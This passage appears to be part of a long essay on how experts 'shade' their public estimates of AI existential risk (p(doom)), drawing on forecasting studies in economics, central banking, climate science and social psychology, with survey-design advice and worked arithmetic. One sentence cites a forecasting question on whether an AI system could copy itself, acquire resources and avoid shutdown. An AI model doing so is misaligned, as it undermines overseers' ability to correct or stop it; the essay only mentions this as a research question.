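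Even people who usually trust averages may therefore hesitate to trust them on existential risk. In *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk*, a forum user says that on most questions they believe the aggregate prediction on forecasting sites such as Metaculus. They wanted to do the same for existential risks but found none of the available aggregates reliable, partly because nobody has good data on whether people who are good at short-range forecasts are also good at long-range ones.

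### Seeing other people's answers

An average of many guesses is often accurate because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. This works less well once people have seen each other's answers. Jan Lorenz and three colleagues tested this in Zurich in 2011 with 144 students, who estimated things like the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. Each student answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between guesses, some saw the average of the others' answers, some saw every answer, and some saw none.

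After students saw other people's answers, their guesses became more similar and they grew more confident, but the group as a whole didn't become more accurate. An outsider who looked only at their final guesses would have seen something like an expert consensus, even though the students had mostly just learned what the others thought.

Zhi Da and Xing Huang found a similar problem among people with real expertise. Their 2020 paper examined Estimize, a website where users forecast company earnings. Users who looked at more of the existing forecasts made better forecasts themselves, but they gave less weight to their private knowledge, which made the average forecast worse. To test whether seeing other forecasts caused this, Da and Huang worked with the site to hide them from randomly chosen users. The average of these independent forecasts was more accurate, and Estimize then hid existing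 forecasts from all users until they had made their own.

Neither experiment was about shading, but people who move their estimates towards a shaded one would add part of its distortion to the average. Earnings forecasters find out within weeks whether they were right, whereas people who estimate p(doom) may copy each other for decades without correction.

### How to design a better survey

Organisers should therefore collect private answers before any discussion. Discussion can still be useful, since a participant may hear a good argument that changes their mind. MIT's study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. Publishing the first round next to the last would let readers see how much the experts agreed before they saw the group's answers. Some attendees of the 2026 summit may have read colleagues' memos before taking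 the survey. Surveying everyone before circulating the memos would have ruled this out.

Surveys should also ask separately for independent impressions and all-things-considered estimates. Suppose nine researchers each have an independent impression of 30% and give half the weight to a famous colleague who says 10%. Their all-things-considered estimates are then 20%. If the colleague privately believes 30% and had said so, the average would be 30%.

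| What the famous colleague says | Average of independent impressions | Average of all-things-considered estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (honest) | 30% | 30% |
| 10% (shaded down) | 28% | 19% |
| 50% (shaded up) | 32% | 41% |

One person's shading moves the average by 2 points if the organiser asks for independent impressions, but by 11 points if the organiser asks only for all-things-considered estimates. Most surveys don't specify which kind of estimate respondents should give, so their averages probably mix the two.

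In a third kind of question, people predict what others will say. Tournament organisers use these questions because they can reward accurate answers without waiting to see whether humanity survives, but the answer isn't a p(doom). Someone who believes 30% and expects the group to say 3% should answer 3%. It is easy to confuse the two. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the expert panel's early results, after readers found an error involving a question of this kind.

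Organisers should publish every answer, or at least the full distribution. A reader could then see that a median of 5% depends on two people in the middle, or that one answer of 0.001% has halved a geometric mean. Grace's team has posted its anonymised data, so anyone can try a different average. For a small group such as the summit's attendees, organisers should leave out job titles and employers to keep the answers anonymous.

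Finally, organisers can test for bias in who responds by randomly varying how hard they try to get an answer. In 2023 Grace's team offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another, and the paid group responded much more often. Grace has suggested paying some people a lot more than $50. If the median estimate fell as more reluctant people responded, the original survey would have been too pessimistic, and if it rose, too optimistic.

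### Asking AI forecasters instead

The Automatic AI Risks Outlook relies on AI forecasters instead of a panel of people. AI forecasters have no careers to protect and don't ignore survey invitations. An organiser can ask them the same question in a hundred different wordings, each in a separate run, so that no answer affects another. That would make it easy to measure wording effects, which Grace's team needed thousands of researchers to study.

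Language models learn from what people write, including decades of published p(doom) estimates and arguments about them. If researchers have shaded their public numbers downward, or campaigners have inflated theirs, a model may have absorbed the distortion. Hiding other people's forecasts from the model while it makes its own would not remove what it learned in training. Repeated runs of one model are not independent opinions, and different models may share errors because they learned from much of the same text.

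Companies also influence how their models talk about AI risk. A company could train its model to sound calm about extinction, or to take the danger very seriously, and either would affect the model's forecast even if no one intended to bias a survey. Organisers could look for this by comparing models from several companies, or versions of one model from before and after the training that shapes its manner. They can also score AI forecasters on questions that resolve within months, but a good record on those questions would not show that the models' estimates of extinction are right.

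## How large the distortion is likely to be

Nobody has measured how much people shade their p(doom), so any estimate of the effect has to start from fields where researchers have measured something similar. Economists, central bankers, climate scientists and students have all had reasons to say something other than what they believed, but most of the forecasters among them made predictions that somebody could later check.

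### Economists who want publicity

An economist who forecasts next year's growth may work for a carmaker that needs an accurate figure to plan production, or may run a consultancy that needs publicity. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) compared forecasters with different employers, using 1,197 forecasts of US growth from the December issues of a business newsletter between 1976 and 1995. It measured how far each forecast was from that year's average forecast. The average distance was 0.82 percentage points for independent forecasters and 0.37 for industrial corporations, which is a big difference when the economy often grows by just 2 or 3% a year.

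The averages were hardly distorted. Neither group consistently forecast too high or too low, and over the whole period the average forecast was more accurate than those of all but one of the 38 firms with long records.

Laster and colleagues explained this with a model in which the most accurate forecaster wins a prize, in the form of publicity, and shares it with anybody who made the same forecast. Suppose ten economists all think there is a 50% chance that growth will be 2%, a 30% chance of 3% and a 20% chance of 1%. If all ten say 2%, each has a 50% chance of winning a tenth of the prize. Someone who switches to 3% has a 30% chance of winning all of it. The switching stops when five say 2%, three say 3% and two say 1%, because everyone's expected winnings are then a tenth of the prize. Half of the economists are predicting something they consider unlikely, but the average of the ten forecasts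 is 2.1%, which equals the expected growth under their shared beliefs.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Independent forecasters also made the largest errors, so some of them may have differed from the average because they had worse methods.

The model is a poor guide to p(doom), because nobody can win a prize for correctly predicting extinction. The "Rolodex hypothesis", which Laster and colleagues also mention, fits better. It holds that some forecasters get attention by being reliably extreme, whether or not they are right, because a journalist who wants a pessimist knows whom to call. Extreme optimists and pessimists might still balance each other, but only if journalists called both equally often.

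Lamont found in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* that economists made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they aged and became better established. According to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996), his data covered 118 economists who answered *Business Week*'s annual survey between 1971 and 1992. With every ten years of experience, their growth forecasts moved another 0.22 percentage points from the average. Economists who stayed with one employer changed little. Forecasts moved away from the average most sharply among 11 economists who founded consulting firms named after themselves, which suggests that the need for publicity mattered more than age.

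Tom Stark of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia repeated the test on his bank's own survey, which keeps forecasters' names secret. His results, in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997), contradicted Lamont's. Even so, anonymity may not have made the forecasters more candid. Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, say that people who answer the Philadelphia survey also publish forecasts under their own names, and give the survey the same numbers for convenience.

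Gemmi and Valchev found that these forecasters gave too little weight to information that everybody had, as people would if they wanted to stand out. The Federal Reserve's internal forecasts, which stay secret for five years, did not show this bias. Gemmi and Valchev estimated that the forecasters' real disagreement was 20 to 80% smaller than it looked, and that shading made the average forecast 30 to 100% more precise. The average improved because each forecaster gave more weight to private information, and the errors in that information cancelled out. If people all state a p(doom) of 10% because it sounds respectable, they hide their private information and the average does not improve.

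### Central bankers without a vote

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. All its members submit inflation forecasts, but only some of them vote. In *Strategic forecasting on the FOMC*, Tillmann (2011) found that non-voting members who wanted higher interest rates forecast more inflation than average, and those who wanted lower rates forecast less. They seem to have used their forecasts to influence colleagues who could vote.

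These central bankers were in much the same position as AI researchers, most of whom have no vote on AI policy but would like to influence the people who do. Some researchers want officials to be more worried and others want them to be calmer. The central bankers also had little to gain in public reputation, because the Federal Reserve released individual forecasts only after about ten years (Tillmann 2011, *Reputation and Forecast Revisions*). The direction of their shading is a better guide to how people shade p(doom) than its size is, since an inflation forecast for the coming year leaves much less room for shading than p(doom) does.

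Honest belief could explain part of the pattern, because someone who expects high inflation has good reason to want higher interest rates. Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2017), in *The Making of Hawks and Doves*, traced members' policy leanings partly to the inflation they had lived through. But honest belief doesn't easily explain why voting would make a difference, since losing a vote shouldn't change what someone believes about inflation. Eichler and Lähner, in *Regional, individual and political determinants of FOMC members' key macroeconomic forecasts*, found a regional bias in the forecasts of regional Federal Reserve bank presidents, which was also stronger among those without a vote.

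### Climate scientists and drama

Climate scientists make predictions about the distant future under political pressure, and critics call them alarmist. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued that this pressure and criticism, together with scientific norms of restraint, lead scientists to "err on the side of least drama". One of their main examples was sea-level rise, which the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had tended to underestimate.

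A prediction can be too low even if nobody shaded it. In its 2007 report, the IPCC excluded a possible speedup in ice-sheet flow from its main sea-level projections because scientists did not yet understand the process well enough to model it. This was cautious, but the panel openly disclosed the omission.

Later checks of climate projections found less understatement than one might expect. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with observations. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, four were too high and three were too low. In 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues checked the IPCC's mid-1990s projection of almost 8 centimetres of sea-level rise over the following 30 years. The actual rise was about 9 centimetres. The IPCC had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres,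 but other errors offset part of that.

The temperature study is only a partial test, because social pressure would affect what scientists say about a model's results more than the model itself. Social pressure may also affect p(doom) more than climate estimates, because an AI researcher who wants to sound moderate can pick a lower number without having to explain a departure from the models, as a climate scientist would.

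### Students who expect an audience

Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, ran an experiment similar to the randomised test that nobody has yet tried on AI researchers. In the 2021 version, students at the University of California, Santa Barbara rated their agreement with statements on sensitive subjects such as reparations for slavery. Braghieri promised anonymity to one randomly chosen group and hinted to the other that fellow students might see their answers and names. The second group's answers were 0.24 standard deviations closer to the views students considered acceptable on campus.

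If AI researchers' estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, as in the earlier examples, a shift of the same relative size would move their average by 6 points. A direct test would need about 270 people per group to detect that shift reliably.

Six points may be too high for AI researchers as a whole, because the students mostly felt pressure in one direction, whereas some AI researchers have reasons to understate their p(doom) and others to overstate it. It could be too low for employees of a single company, who risk more than a student filling in a survey.

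Braghieri also measured how informative students' answers were by testing how well they predicted things such as the students' background and behaviour. Orlando reports in *Political Opinions Under Pressure* that in the final study, which covered two campuses, public answers were 30 to 50% less informative than private ones. The loss was large because moderates and conservatives shaded their answers more than liberals did, so a listener could not tell whether a liberal answer was sincere or a concession by a conservative. Braghieri calls this "scrambling".

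Other students were fairly good at guessing the average gap between public and private answers but poor at guessing which students accounted for it. Similarly, someone who correctly suspects that AI researchers shade down by 4 points on average would have difficulty telling how much any particular researcher shades. Shading could therefore make individual p(doom)s much less informative while barely changing the average.

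### Putting numbers on p(doom)

The error in the average public figure is:

(share who shade up × points added) − (share who shade down × points subtracted)

Suppose 40% of the people who state a p(doom) in public shade it down by 10 percentage points and the rest are honest. The average stated p(doom) is then 4 points too low. A newcomer who gives that average 70% weight ends up 2.8 points too low. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

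| What public speakers do | Error in the average public figure | Error for a newcomer who gives it 70% weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20% shade down by 10 points | 2 points low | 1.4 points low |
| 40% shade down by 10 points | 4 points low | 2.8 points low |
| 40% shade down by 20 points | 8 points low | 5.6 points low |
| 40% shade down by 10 points, 20% shade up by 10 | 2 points low | 1.4 points low |
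| 40% shade down by 10 points, 20% shade up by 20 | None | None |
| 20% shade down by 10 points, 40% shade up by 10 | 2 points high | 1.4 points high |
| 40% shade up by 20 points | 8 points high | 5.6 points high |

These shares are guesses, but an average error of 10 points would require about half of all speakers to shade by 20 points in the same direction. The other half would have to show no net shading, contrary to both the people who accuse the field of hiding its fears and those who accuse it of exaggerating them. An error of 2 to 6 points in either direction seems more plausible and is consistent with the students' 6 points.

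This range applies to a group whose members put p(doom) at around 30%. Someone who believes 5% can't shade down by 10 points. If everyone in a group believed 5% and 40% of them divided their odds by 2.4, as in the earlier examples, those who shaded would each say about 2% and the group's average would fall by only about 1 point.

### When errors cancel and when they add up

When equal numbers of people shade their odds up and down by the same factor, the effects don't cancel exactly, and the average stated probability moves towards 50%. Suppose everyone in a group believes p(doom) is 5%, but a fifth divide their odds by 2.4 and another fifth multiply theirs by 2.4. The first fifth say about 2% and the second about 11%, so the average rises by 0.7 points. If everyone believes 80% instead, the two fifths say 62.5% and about 91%, and the average falls by 1.4 points.

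Errors that cancel on average may not cancel for someone who listens to only one side. Imagine one newcomer who follows cautious academics, 40% of whom shade down by 10 points, and another who follows campaigners, 40% of whom shade up by 10. Each newcomer gives 70% weight to the estimates of the people they follow. The first ends up 2.8 points too low and the second 2.8 points too high. Their average error is zero, but their estimates are 5.6 points further apart than if everyone had been honest.

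Errors can also build up if experts learn from each other's public figures. Let s be the average amount by which speakers shade down, and v the weight that every expert gives to the average public figure when forming their own view. Shading lowers the public figure, which lowers what experts sincerely believe, which lowers the public figure again. The total error settles at:

s / (1 − v)

If s is 4 points and v is 0.5, the average publicly stated p(doom) ends up 8 points too low. Half of that is shading, and the other half is the drop in people's sincere beliefs that the shading causes. A newcomer who gives the public average 70% weight would end up 5.6 points too low, instead of 2.8 if sincere beliefs had not dropped. Upward shading would build up in the same way.

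### Honest disagreement is much larger

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and examined why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a sceptical group of nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The concerned group consisted of 11 safety researchers and others who knew the subject well from their research, many of them suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

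The participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts, arguing in an online forum and talking one to one by video. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31. Everyone estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, which the organisers defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
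|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about 5 points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. The discussions may not have caused much of this change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 was released.

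At the end, the two medians still differed by a factor of about 208 in odds. If shading had widened the gap as much as possible, with every concerned participant multiplying their odds by 2.4 and every sceptic dividing theirs by 2.4, the medians of their real beliefs would be about 9.4% and 0.29%, which still differ by a factor of 36 in odds.

Rosenberg and colleagues also found signs that the disagreement was sincere. Both groups expected AI to outperform humans at almost all economically useful thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They also gave similar probabilities, 30% and 40% respectively, for a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years. Sceptics who wanted to sound calm would have had little reason to give a figure as high as 30%. The groups differed mainly about timing. The median sceptic expected AI to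 displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected it in 2045.

The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might narrow the disagreement between the groups. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A typical pair of opponents were 22.7 points apart, and learning the answer would be expected to narrow that gap by only 1.2 points.

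The organisers chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups is wider than it would be between two randomly chosen researchers. Shading might also have influenced what some participants sincerely believed before the project began. Both groups would find it among the most informative things to learn whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues thought this was probably because people treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, but a colleague's shaded number could therefore influence them too.

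Participants within each group in the institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk also disagreed widely. Most of the 29 AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 somewhere between one in a thousand and near certainty. The superforecasters' highest answer was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero answer. Much of their range has little practical meaning, since few people can tell a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-trillion risk. Even so, shading by a factor of 2.4 would be hard to notice in either group.

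For a newcomer who asks only one expert, shading is a smaller source of error than chance. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the average of n randomly chosen experts typically misses the average of the whole field by 25/√n points, which is 25 points for one expert, about 4 for 40, and 1.25 for 400. A shading error of 4 points stays the same however many experts the newcomer asks, so in a large survey it can exceed the error due to chance.

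### Why a few points can still matter

A small error could change a decision that depends on a threshold. Suppose a government will require licences for advanced AI if experts' average stated p(doom) is at least 10%. If the experts believe 12% on average but shading lowers the stated average to 8%, the government won't require licences. Shading in the other direction could lead it to require licences when it otherwise wouldn't have.

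An error of this size would usually make no difference. If the experts' real average is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 40%, understating it by 4 points changes the government's decision only when the real average is between 10 and 14%, which has a 10% chance. Some people also have thresholds so low that shading wouldn't change their decisions. One sceptic in the 2023 project thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

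When a small error does change the decision, the loss may be small relative to the catastrophe but still large in absolute terms. Suppose the catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, and a policy certain to prevent it would do 10. The policy is worth adopting if the probability of catastrophe is above 10%. At 12%, it prevents 12 units of expected harm, so wrongly rejecting it loses 2. At 8%, it prevents 8, so wrongly adopting it also loses 2. If 100 units represents the deaths of 8 billion people, 2 units is equivalent to 160 million deaths.

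Real thresholds may not be so carefully chosen. A minister might treat 10% as the point where a risk becomes serious because it is a round number. The correct decision near that threshold could then be clear, so an error of a few points could do much more damage.

The average can also be nearly right while the most widely repeated estimate is badly wrong. If one speaker in 20 shades their estimate by 20 points, the average is off by only 1 point, but anyone who relies mainly on that speaker because the speaker is famous is misled far more.

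Well-known people may not state their true estimates either, since the economists in Lamont's study whose forecasts were furthest from the average were those with firms named after them.
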